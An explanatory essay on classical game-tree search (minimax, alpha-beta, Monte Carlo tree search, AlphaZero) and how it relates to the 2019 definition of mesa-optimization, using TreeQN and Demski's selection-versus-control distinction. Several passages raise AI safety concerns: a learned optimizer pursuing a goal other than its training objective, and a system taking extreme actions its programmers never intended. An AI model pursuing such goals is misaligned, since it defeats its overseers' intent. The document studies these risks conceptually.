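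The candidates are the legal moves in the current position, about 35 in a typical chess position. A program can list them almost instantly, but evaluating them is much harder because the value of each move depends on how the opponent replies, how the program answers, and so on. The program therefore builds a tree of continuations for each move and uses it to score the move. In the generate-and-evaluate template, the generator lists the moves, and the whole tree is part of the evaluation.

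The tree needs its own generator to produce the positions that could follow, so one search is nested inside another. The outer search compares a few dozen moves, while the inner one may produce millions of positions that are not candidates for the program's output.

### Minimax

In a game, the opponent makes half of the choices. Chess and Go are also *zero-sum*, which means that a position worth some number to one player is worth minus that number to the opponent, as Hsu explains in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*.

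*Minimax* assumes that the program will always choose the highest value and the opponent the lowest. It defines the value V(p) of a position p as follows:

- If the game is over at p, or the program has reached its depth limit, V(p) is the score that the evaluation function gives to p.
- If it is the program's turn, V(p) is the highest value among the positions one move later.
- If it is the opponent's turn, V(p) is the lowest value among the positions one move later.

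The definition is recursive because the value of a position depends on the values of later positions, down to the *leaves*, where the tree stops. In the following tree, the program has two moves, L and R, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher numbers are better for the program.

```
Program to move
├── L (opponent to move)
│   ├── 3
│   └── 12
└── R (opponent to move)
    ├── 2
    └── 20
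```

1. After L, the opponent can choose 3 or 12 and picks 3, so L is worth 3.
2. After R, the opponent can choose 2 or 20 and picks 2, so R is worth 2.
3. The program compares 3 with 2 and plays L.

The highest score in the tree is 20, but the program can reach it only if the opponent makes a mistake. If the scores at the leaves are right, playing L guarantees at least 3 against any opponent. Against someone who tosses a coin to choose each reply, however, R is the better choice, because it is worth 11 on average and L is worth 7.5.

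Half of the choices in a minimax tree are for the lowest score, because on the opponent's turns the program is predicting what the opponent will do. Someone who examined only those turns would wrongly conclude that the program was searching for bad positions.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls the combination of look-ahead and an evaluation function the search-evaluation architecture. Alan Turing proposed it, together with minimax, in a 1952 paper, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

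### Alpha-beta pruning

Plain minimax has to examine every leaf. With 35 moves in each position, there are about 1.8 billion leaves after six moves, three by each player. *Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer but examines fewer leaves.

In the small tree, the program first examines both replies to L and finds that L is worth 3. It then examines the first reply to R, which leads to a score of 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so R is worth at most 2, whatever the other reply leads to. Since L is already better, the program skips the last leaf, which has a score of 20.

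Alpha is the score that the program can already guarantee, which is 3 at this point. Beta is the score that the opponent can already hold the program to. The program stops examining a position once these scores show that the position's value cannot affect the choice of move. *Alpha Beta*, a reference page on chess programming, quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying that people play like this, but that Turing, Claude Shannon and other early chess programmers did not notice it. Newell and Simon dated the method's use in chess programs from about 1958.

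The savings depend on the order of the moves. If the program had started with R, it would have needed all four leaves. With the best possible order, a tree with B moves in each position and a depth of D requires

B^⌈D/2⌉ + B^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 leaves,

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For the small tree this is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For 35 moves and a depth of six it is 85,749 instead of 1.8 billion, so good ordering allows a program to look about twice as far ahead for the same work. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a leading chess program, uses a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one.

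Alpha-beta pruning never changes the value of the best move. Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts. One relies on the best legal move being better than passing the turn. This is usually true in chess but fails in some endgames, where every move makes the player's position worse.

In 1975 Newell and Simon thought that experience had made brute-force search look much less promising for playing good chess, although no theory ruled it out. Deep Blue's victory 22 years later counts only partly against that judgement because, according to Silver and colleagues, the strongest programs of this type combine a vast alpha-beta search with many heuristics and with position features that grandmasters helped choose.

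### Leaf evaluations and backed-up values

In the small tree, 3, 12, 2 and 20 are *leaf evaluations*, which the program computes from each position alone. The values of L (3) and R (2) are *backed-up values*, which it computes by comparing the values of later positions.

The version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues examined calculated its leaf evaluations as a weighted sum:

e(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

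Here s is a position, each φ is a feature such as the number of pawns or king safety, and each w is the weight of that feature. Programmers chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

Suppose a simpler program counts only material, with 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. Its queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. If the program stops searching after its own move, the capture scores +1. If it searches one move further, it includes the opponent's recapture of the queen, and the score is −8. The extra move lowers the capture's backed-up value by nine points, even though the evaluation function is the same. To avoid such errors, Stockfish continues any unfinished exchange of captures and checks before it evaluates a leaf.

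The objective is to win the game, which neither number measures directly. If a program could search every line to the end, every leaf of the tree would be a win, draw or loss, and it would need no estimates. This is impossible for most chess positions, so a move's score depends on the evaluation function, the depth of the search, and the assumption about the opponent.

### Monte Carlo tree search

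Minimax needs good leaf evaluations to play well, and programmers struggled to write them for Go. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which appeared in 2006, can work without them. Plaat recalls that it startled researchers like himself, who had learned to make programs try every move. It deliberately skipped some moves and still played Go much better than minimax.

It evaluates a position by playing many games from there to the end. If random play from a position wins 60 games out of 100, its score is 0.6. The program needs the rules, in order to make moves and recognize who has won, but nobody has to write down what a good position looks like. The usual form repeats four steps:

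1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, using a rule to choose among them, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. *Expansion.* It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* It plays random moves from there until the game ends.
4. *Backup.* It adds the result to the running average of every move it selected on the way down.

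When time runs out, the program uses these statistics to choose a move at the root. Baier's *Research Summary* describes the method as a combination of best-first search and Monte Carlo evaluation.

The program's choice of move depends on the selection rule. Suppose the four numbers in the small tree are the results of games that go through those positions. If the program chooses replies at random, R averages 11 and L averages 7.5, so it wrongly prefers R. More random games will not correct this, because they only measure the same averages more precisely. *UCT*, another reference page on chess programming, describes this flaw. A losing move can look good if only one reply refutes it and random play usually misses that reply.

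### The UCT rule

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated the choice at each position as a gambler's problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones that still need testing. Their rule, *UCT* (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), selects the move with the highest value of

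Q(s, a) + 2C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the position and a is a possible move there.
- Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the games in which the program selected a at s, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.
- N(s) is the number of times the program has made a selection at s.
- N(s, a) is the number of times it has selected a there.
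- ln is the natural logarithm.
- C is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours moves it has seldom tried.

The second part of the formula is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the program selects the move and grows slowly when the program selects other moves.

Dividing the numbers in the small tree by 20 puts every result between 0 and 1. The opponent's replies to R give the program 0.1 and 1, so they are worth 0.9 and 0 to the opponent. With C = 1/√2, the bonus is √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a)). The next table starts after one visit to each reply.

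| Visits to "2" | Visits to "20" | UCT score of "2" | UCT score of "20" | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.08 | 1.18 | "2" |
| 2 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.48 | "2" |
| 3 | 1 | 1.86 | 1.67 | "2" |
| 4 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.79 | "2" |
| 5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.89 | "20" |

The opponent's better reply gets four visits in a row. By then the bonus for the neglected reply has grown enough to earn it another visit, in case the first result was unlucky. The same calculation for the replies to L gives these averages, on the original scale:

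| Visits to each move | Average for L | Average for R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| in the limit | 3 | 2 |

L is ahead after six visits, falls behind again when the program retries the reply worth 20, and is clearly ahead by the 100th visit. The averages approach the minimax values even though the program never takes a minimum, but they do so slowly because it never completely stops testing the worse replies.

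Kocsis and Szepesvári sketched a proof that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulated games grows. They also tested UCT on random game trees, some with two moves per position and a depth of 20, others with eight moves and a depth of eight. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta did, while uniform random sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate. These tests used a different bonus from the one in the proof. Random trees also lack much of the structure of real games, so the result doesn't show which method will play chess better.

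A slot machine is also an imperfect model of the problem. A gambler loses money on every bad play, but a program loses only a little time when it simulates a bad move, and only the move it finally plays counts. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a program that has to make a series of decisions.

### AlphaZero

In AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, a neural network guides the search. Given a position s, the network outputs a *policy*, which gives each move a probability, P(s, a), and a *value*, v, which estimates the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. The program uses the policy to help choose which moves to explore and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to.

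The program uses v in place of the result of a random game, so "Monte Carlo" no longer describes it very well. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) note that its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had already dropped the random games. AlphaZero selects the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q, N(s) and N(s, a) have the same meanings as in UCT, except that Q now averages the network's estimates and any final results that the search reaches. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. With UCT, the bonus for an untried move is infinite, so the program tries every move at least once. Here the 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite. If c is 1 and the position has been visited 100 times, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 has a bonus of 3, but one with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.01. The program may never try the less probable move,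 even though it is legal.

AlphaZero usually plays the move it has visited most, which is often also the move with the highest average value. When the two differ, the higher average may be due to chance, as when one move averages 0.52 over 600 visits and another averages 0.60 over two. Kocsis and Szepesvári's program instead returned the move with the highest average.

During training, AlphaZero played against itself, choosing each move with probability proportional to its visit count. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to bring v closer to the game's final result and the policy closer to the proportions of visits. Newell and Simon had complained that chess programs usually applied what they learned about a position only to that position, and so rediscovered the same facts in different branches. AlphaZero's training carries such information over to other positions and later games.

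AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The match doesn't show whether averaging is better than minimax, because the programs also had different evaluation functions and ran on different hardware. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs using Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta.

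They suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a move allows ten replies, each with a true value of 0.5, and the network's estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. The average estimate will probably be close to 0.5, but minimax takes the lowest, which may be close to 0.4. This explanation is plausible, but the match did not test it separately.

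AlphaZero is not an example of learned search, because people wrote its search procedure and training produced only the network that the procedure uses. Whether a chess network can also learn to look ahead internally is a separate question. Silver (2016) reported that the networks of an earlier program, AlphaGo, played Go without any look-ahead by the surrounding program and matched leading Monte Carlo programs that simulated thousands of random games.

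### The four questions

The following table applies the four questions to the outer search, in which the candidates are the moves at the root.

| | Minimax | Monte Carlo tree search with UCT | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the candidates? | the rules of the game | the rules of the game | the rules, with a learned policy that directs attention |
| Can someone change the scoring alone? | yes, by replacing the leaf evaluation | yes, by changing what counts as a win | only partly, because the policy reflects the old scoring |
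| How does the score affect the choice? | the highest backed-up value wins | the highest average wins | higher averages attract visits, and the most visited move wins |
| What does the program return? | one move at the root | one move at the root | one move at the root |

All three programs fit the template, but scoring and producing are less separate inside the tree than they appear in the table. Alpha-beta uses scores to decide which positions to skip, and Monte Carlo tree search uses them to decide which branches to extend.

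Training moves some of the results of earlier searches into AlphaZero's generator, the policy. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A minimax program could reverse the sign of its evaluation function and search for ways to get checkmated. Reversing AlphaZero's values would leave its policy unchanged, so its search would still favor moves that were good under the old rules. This resembles test incorporation, but the policy only makes good moves more likely and does not guarantee that the moves it proposes pass any test.

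Each program returns a move that it has scored, but most of the items it scores are positions further down the tree, which it evaluates to judge the moves at the root. The visitor in the earlier example likewise worked out routes in order to choose a hotel. Minimax also predicts a line of play, in this case L followed by the reply worth 3, but it commits only to L and can search again after the opponent replies. So if a researcher finds scored positions inside a network, they may not be the options the network is choosing between.

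### What the visit counts optimize

AlphaZero's programmers designed its selection rule by hand. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché et al., 2020) showed that the rule approximately solves an optimization problem that the programmers had not written into the program.

Let y be a set of probabilities for the moves in a position, with y(a) as the probability of move a. The problem is to find the y that maximizes

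Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y).

The sum is the average value of a move chosen with those probabilities. KL(P, y), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far y is from the network's policy P. It equals Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / y(a)), which is zero if y and P are the same. The second part therefore penalizes departures from the policy, which is what "regularized" means here.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a position has A legal moves and N visits,

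λ = c√N / (A + N).

As N grows, λ shrinks, so the search values count for more and the policy for less. Suppose there are two moves. The policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, but the search values are 0.5 and 0.7. If c is 1 and these values stay fixed, the solution gives the second move the following probabilities:

| Visits | Probability of the second move |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
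| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

Grill and colleagues proved that AlphaZero always selects the move for which a small increase in visits would raise the quantity above fastest. Here y is the proportion of visits to each move, counting one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. If the solution stays fixed, no proportion differs from its value in the solution by more than (A − 1)/(A + N). With 35 moves (A) and 800 visits (N), that is about four percentage points. In a real search the solution changes with the values, so this limit does not apply exactly. Grill and colleagues obtained a similar result for UCT, with a different penalty and with equal probabilities in place of the learned policy.

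This makes AlphaZero's objective harder to locate. The rules define the result of the game, the network estimates it, and the search averages those estimates. But the visits approximately maximize a quantity that also includes the penalty, and AlphaZero never computes or stores that quantity. It follows from the selection rule and the way visits accumulate. An engineer who found Q in the program's memory might conclude that the program maximizes Q. In the example, the engineer would then predict the second move after ten visits, although the solution still gives the first move a probability of 76%.

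A system can therefore behave as if it were optimizing a quantity that it does not represent. Such descriptions can be too easy to produce, because almost any rule maximizes some quantity if a theorist may choose the quantity afterwards, but this one also led to a better algorithm. Grill and colleagues calculated the solution exactly and used it instead of the visit counts to guide the search, choose actions and provide training targets. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) draws on their work.

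They compared their version with a scaled-down copy of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has up to 18 possible actions, their version did much better with five simulations for each decision. Five visits can't cover 18 actions and can express probabilities only coarsely, but the exact solution avoids both problems. With about 24 or more simulations, the two versions performed similarly in that game. This fits the theory, in which the proportions of visits get closer to the exact solution as the number of simulations grows. On several other Atari games, the new version still did better with 50 simulations.

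## The 2019 definition of mesa-optimization compared with the classical account

AlphaZero's visit counts approximately maximize a quantity that the program never computes or stores. Under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019, an optimizer has to contain a representation of its objective, so this quantity can't be AlphaZero's objective. They distinguished a system's goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, from its purpose, which is what people or a training process optimized it to do, so every trained network has a purpose even if it has no goal.

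"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an *optimizer* if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The base optimizer searches through *learned algorithms*, the procedures a model could end up with after training, and selects among them by the *base objective*, such as the reward in a video game. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

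### The four parts of the definition

The search has to happen inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues didn't define searching further, but they gave two examples. Learning algorithms go through possible weights and improve them, and planning algorithms go through possible plans and pick good ones. The first example is broader than the generate-and-evaluate template, because basic gradient descent fits that template poorly. The definition also leaves out the generator, which was half of Newell and Simon's account of a problem.

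In the 2019 definition, the search space may consist of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar", where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The elements of this space are the options themselves, whereas the problem space in the Tower of Hanoi contained situations, and a solution was a path through them. The definition sets no minimum size for the space, so a program that compares two hotels could qualify.

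Under the 2019 definition, the system looks for elements that score high, but not necessarily for the highest, so a hill climber that stops at a local maximum is still an optimizer. The definition doesn't require the system to return the elements it scores, although Hubinger and colleagues also described the mesa-objective as the criterion for selecting between possible outputs. AlphaZero fits that description because it chooses among the legal moves.

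The last part, an explicitly represented objective, is the hardest to apply. The paper's glossary uses "internally-represented" instead, and the paper gives no rule for deciding what counts under either wording. In February 2021, on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, interviewer Daniel Filan described a badly written maze program to Hubinger. Its variable *my_utility* measures path length, and its function *my_maximizer* actually minimizes whatever it receives, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of path length. The objective therefore depends on how the program uses the variable, and a researcher who found only the variable would get the objective backwards.

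### Why behaviour doesn't settle the question

Hubinger and colleagues held that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Their first example of a non-optimizer was a bottle cap, for which they cited a 2018 essay by Filan. The cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by considering possible ways to hold water in. Their other example was the image classifier. Gradient descent searches for weights that produce few errors, but the finished classifier does not, in general, search for anything.

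One can still describe such things as if they had goals. The paper calls the goal that a system appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*. More exactly, this is the objective that someone would recover through perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goal from its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which gives a score of 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. This description is true but uninformative, because any object can be described the same way.

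OpenAI Five was a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. On AXRP, Hubinger said that the agents clearly had the behavioural objective of winning. He didn't know how they worked internally, but he guessed that they were mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected because they won games, with little search and no coherent objective.

Filan asked why anyone would define optimization by internal structure when gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger agreed that it does, but replied that two models can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. Selection for good behaviour doesn't favour either model, but the training process's *inductive biases* do favour one. These are its tendencies to produce some models, such as simpler ones, rather than others that perform equally well. To estimate whether these biases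 favour optimizers, researchers have to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is.

This is a good reason for the choice, but the choice makes the definition difficult to use. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, because "optimizer" had no general and precise definition and people had only a limited ability to interpret networks. Asked in 2021 how many trained networks were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea but guessed that most were not.

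### TreeQN, the paper's example

For a concrete picture of a network that optimizes, Hubinger and colleagues pointed to TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, designed for playing video games. It chooses an action as follows:

1. The first layers turn the screen into a list of numbers that represents the current situation.
2. For each available action, a *transition function* predicts the list for the next situation, and a *reward function* predicts the immediate reward.
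3. The network repeats step 2 from every predicted situation, down to a fixed depth. This produces a tree of all possible sequences of actions of that length.
4. A *value function* scores the predicted situations.
5. A backup rule combines the scores and rewards into one value for each action that is available now, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value.

People fixed the layout of the tree, while training set the three functions together. The backup rule resembles the one in minimax, but there is no opponent, and the network takes a weighted average instead of the maximum. If the values at a node are x₁, x₂ and so on, the backed-up value is

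b = Σ xᵢ · e^xᵢ / Σ e^xⱼ,

so higher values get more weight. Suppose that one action leads to situations worth 1 and 3, and leave out the rewards and any scores from higher in the tree. The weights are about 0.12 and 0.88, and the action is worth 2.76. An action that leads to two situations worth 2.8 each is worth 2.8, so the network prefers it, although the best plan begins with the other action. Farquhar and colleagues chose the average because a strict maximum would let training adjust only the best branch.

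TreeQN did better on average than a comparable network without a tree in eight of nine Atari games. In *Seaquest*, for example, the network without a tree scored 3,465, while TreeQN scored 9,302 with a tree one step deep and 8,241 with a tree two steps deep. Looking further ahead made little consistent difference in these games. Much of the benefit seems to have come from estimating rewards and later values separately, though deeper trees did help in a box-pushing puzzle.

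Hubinger and colleagues called TreeQN an optimizer "by design", so it is not an example of learned search. They asked readers to imagine an ordinary network learning a similar algorithm by itself. To show this was possible, they cited experiments in which *recurrent networks*, which pass information from one step to the next, had learned optimization algorithms.

It is also less certain than it seems that TreeQN considers plans. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agents often didn't go on to take the actions on their highest-scoring branches. Some of this may be harmless, since the agent builds a new tree after every move, and the new tree may favour a different action. But the researchers also found that training the network to make its predicted situations match the real ones didn't improve its play. They remarked that one could equally regard TreeQN as a network without a model of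 the world, whose layers are arranged in a tree. If even a tree's designers can't be sure that its nodes represent future situations, this will be harder still to establish for a tree that arose in training without being designed.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied to Hubinger and colleagues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A *selection* process can try any of its options, gets feedback on each, and then returns one. A typical example is simulated annealing, a variant of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape local peaks. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single course, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

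Demski counted the slot-machine problem from the discussion of UCT as control because the gambler bears the gains and losses from every play, whereas a program that uses the same rule to simulate games is doing selection.

In Demski's view, the 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control. It therefore leaves out thermostats and also plants, which achieve complex results in complex environments without any apparent internal representation of a target. It may also leave out a missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world, if the missile calculates its course from a formula instead of comparing possible courses. A chess program involves both control and selection, because every move counts in a real game but the program chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones.

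A selection process can also contain a control problem. Each evaluation takes time that the search can't get back, so deciding which candidate to examine next is a matter of control. Newell and Simon held that intelligence consists in making this decision wisely, so in Demski's terms their theory was about control as much as selection.

Demski tried several ways to separate selection from control exactly and found counterexamples. A thermostat that measures the temperature perfectly is still a controller, so good feedback doesn't make something a selection process. Evolution is a selection process even though every generation has to survive, so selection can't be defined as a process in which only the final result matters. Demski ended up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one.

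The practical concern is that a system might pursue something harmful by control alone. Demski thought such a system could be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance. Hubinger accepted on AXRP that models other than mesa-optimizers may also be worth worrying about.

### What changed

The next table compares Newell and Simon's definition of a problem with the 2019 definition, as it applies to trained networks.

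| | Newell and Simon | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for candidates | a test, which they pass or fail | a score, where higher is better |
| Where the standard comes from | whoever poses the problem | training |
| What candidates consist of | symbol structures | anything the network can represent |
| What the account is for | building and explaining problem solvers | recognizing a procedure that nobody wrote |

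A score can do everything a test does. In the maze with red doors, Hubinger and colleagues wrote the base objective as 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, which is a pass-or-fail test. A problem solver with a test can stop at the first success, but one that maximizes a score with many levels may always have a reason to continue. Hubinger and colleagues worried, among other things, that such a system would take extreme actions its programmers never intended.

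Classical programs used scores too, but mainly to estimate how close a candidate was to passing the test. The 2019 definition has a single function whose score is the objective, so it has no separate place for an estimate. If a chess network gives positions a number that roughly tracks its chances of winning, the definition doesn't determine whether the mesa-objective is winning or that number. A* showed that an estimate and an objective can differ a great deal.

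Replacing the test in a classical program changes what the program looks for, but rewriting the base objective after training does not change what a mesa-optimizer does unless people train the network again. Hubinger and colleagues compared this, only as an analogy, with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them other goals, so that some decide not to have children.

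Newell and Simon's candidates were expressions that a person could read, such as formulas. In the Atari version of TreeQN, each candidate situation is a list of 512 numbers, none of which has to represent anything we have a name for. A researcher can still find the candidates because the designers fixed which part of the network holds which branch. A network that learned to search through training alone might not keep its candidates in separate parts.

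The last change is a matter of degree, because Newell and Simon also studied procedures that nobody wrote. They knew what the generator and the test were in their own programs, which they had written, but they also applied the theory to people, whom they asked to think aloud. Researchers who study a network can measure every number inside it, but they don't have a running commentary from someone who knows what the steps are for.

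### Where the definition came from

None of the 2019 paper's 35 references is to work by Newell or Simon or to a textbook on search. The classical definition may still have influenced the paper, since people seldom cite the textbooks they learned a subject from, but the references provide no direct evidence that the paper's definition came from it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" cites sources outside the classical literature on search. It relied on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky for measuring optimization, and Demski likewise traced the prevailing idea of an "optimization process" partly to Yudkowsky. The paper cited AlphaZero as a successful combination of search and learning, and mentioned planning algorithms as a familiar example without citing a source.

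A longer chain of citations does lead to Newell. Hubinger and colleagues cited the TreeQN paper by Farquhar and colleagues, who cited Knuth and Moore's *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (1975) for look-ahead search. Knuth and Moore cited a 1958 paper on chess programs by Newell and his collaborators. The 2017 AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues also cites Knuth and Moore. But these papers are linked by game-tree search, and nothing in the chain concerns the definition of a problem as a test and a generator.

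The two definitions share a form and a background, but it has not been proven that the 2019 definition was derived from the classical one. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, Newell, Simon and Shaw developed some of the basic ideas behind all computer chess programs. Their 1958 program combined a search for good moves with rules of thumb that reduced the number of moves to explore. AlphaZero belongs to the tradition they helped start, and Hubinger and colleagues used AlphaZero to explain when search is worthwhile.

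### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target a process hits. Someone first ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and counts those at least as good as the one that the process achieved. If all outcomes are equally likely without optimization, then

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

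The result is in *bits*, and each bit halves the possibilities. Opening a lock that accepts one of 10,000 possible codes takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Finding one of the best four routes out of 1,024 takes 8 bits.

The measure depends only on the outcome. In Simon's example, opening either safe picks out one combination in 10^20, or about 66 bits, although the clicks make one safe much quicker to open. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure ignored the number of trials. *How to measure optimisation power* questions what counts as a random try. A sentence is far less likely to come from drawing letters at random than from drawing whole words, so the same sentence can represent very different numbers of bits.

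A bottle cap would also score well on this measure, since few randomly shaped pieces of plastic keep water in a bottle. Yudkowsky himself described a car as an optimized object. The measure doesn't distinguish an optimizer from something an optimizer made. Hubinger and colleagues added the requirement of internal search.

Hubinger and colleagues used bits to describe how optimization is divided between the base optimizer and the learned algorithm. They hypothesized that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits of optimization power. The base optimizer can supply them during training by selecting well-tuned heuristics, or the learned algorithm can supply them later by searching for a good action in each case. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a learned search would be pointless. Chess has far too many different positions for a few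 simple rules to be enough, and they thought that a network trained to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

### A model of when search pays

They expressed this argument in a small model:

x* = argmax (P − f(x)) / N + x, with P − f(x) ≥ 0.

The terms have the following meanings:

- N is the number of different situations, or *instances*, in the environment. Each needs a completely different policy.
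- P is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the learned algorithm supplies by searching each time it faces an instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits that the base optimizer must spend to produce a learned algorithm capable of x bits of search.
- *argmax* means the value of x that makes the expression as large as possible, and x* is that value.

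The base optimizer uses f(x) to build the search and has P − f(x) left for tuning heuristics. It has to divide this remainder among N instances, whereas the learned algorithm can apply all x of its bits to each instance.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) is x². One more bit of search adds 1 to the total for each instance and removes about 2x/N bits of tuning. Adding search is worthwhile until these are equal, at x = N/2. But x can't exceed 100, because building a search of 100 bits uses up all 10,000.

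| Instances, N | Best amount of search, x* | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search improves the total by 0.25%. With a thousand, it makes the total ten times larger, and all of the training goes into building the search. Hubinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in nature. Natural selection is spread across many different environments, so plants evolved fairly simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot.

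"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The model adds up bits of tuning and bits of search as if they were interchangeable, and it ignores the limit that computing time places on x. It also assumes that training will find the best x. The paper explains elsewhere that training might not, because gradient descent improves a system in small steps, and a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before the procedure helps at all.

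The most important assumption is that f doesn't depend on N, so a search procedure takes the same effort to build however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues defended it by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they admitted that the effort wouldn't be completely independent of N. If f(x) is instead N · x²/10, the effort is the same as before with ten instances but rises in proportion to their number, and the best x is 5 in all three rows of the table. Search still supplies a growing share of the total, because there is less tuning for each instance, but the network no longer does more search as the environment becomes more varied.

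Newell's trade-off between generality and power gives some reason to expect that a search needs more knowledge as it handles more kinds of instance. An effective search has to predict what each option leads to and score the results, and both may require separate knowledge of each kind of instance. If all the instances obey the same rules, as chess positions do, one way of predicting and scoring may work for all of them, and the original assumption of a fixed requirement is more reasonable.

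AlphaZero illustrates both possibilities. Silver and colleagues used the same search algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and each network handled every position in its own game. But they trained a separate network for each game, for 700,000 steps each.

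## Assumptions kept from classical search, and the case against them

In the toy model of when search is useful, search is one procedure that works much the same everywhere. Programmers can ensure this by writing a loop once and reusing it. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network this way, so a learned search may not resemble a hand-written one.

The 2019 definition, together with the arguments for expecting learned search, takes over four assumptions from written programs:

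- the system stores its objective apart from whatever proposes options;
- the candidates are solutions or parts of solutions;
- search is a loop that runs one step after another;
- one general procedure serves many problems.

The definition's wording contains the first assumption and strongly suggests the second. The other two come from the examples people have in mind and the reasons they give for expecting training to produce search.

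### An objective stored apart from the proposals

A programmer has practical reasons to keep the objective separate. Each user of a navigation program enters a different destination, so the programmer can't build one destination into the road lookup. If the program returns bad routes, it also helps to know which code evaluates them.

Training provides neither reason. If training rewards the same thing on every example, the network never has to switch objectives, and its proposals can incorporate knowledge of the objective, as in test incorporation.

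Suppose a warehouse robot's network has learned to deliver parcels, and every parcel in training went to dock 3. One part of the network proposes three routes, all ending at dock 3, and another part picks the shortest. This fits the generate-and-evaluate template, with route length as the only score. A researcher who took that score for the mesa-objective would conclude that the robot seeks short journeys. But the shortest journey is to stay put, which the robot never does because its generator never proposes it. The robot's goal depends on both the score and the generator. Changing the score could not send parcels to dock 5, because the generator would still propose only routes to dock 3.

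The requirement is also hard to apply to people. Hubinger and colleagues treated human brains as mesa-optimizers that evolution produced, and wrote of an objective function stored in the brain. It isn't clear what, if anything, a brain represents explicitly, so a strict reading of the requirement might exclude their main example.

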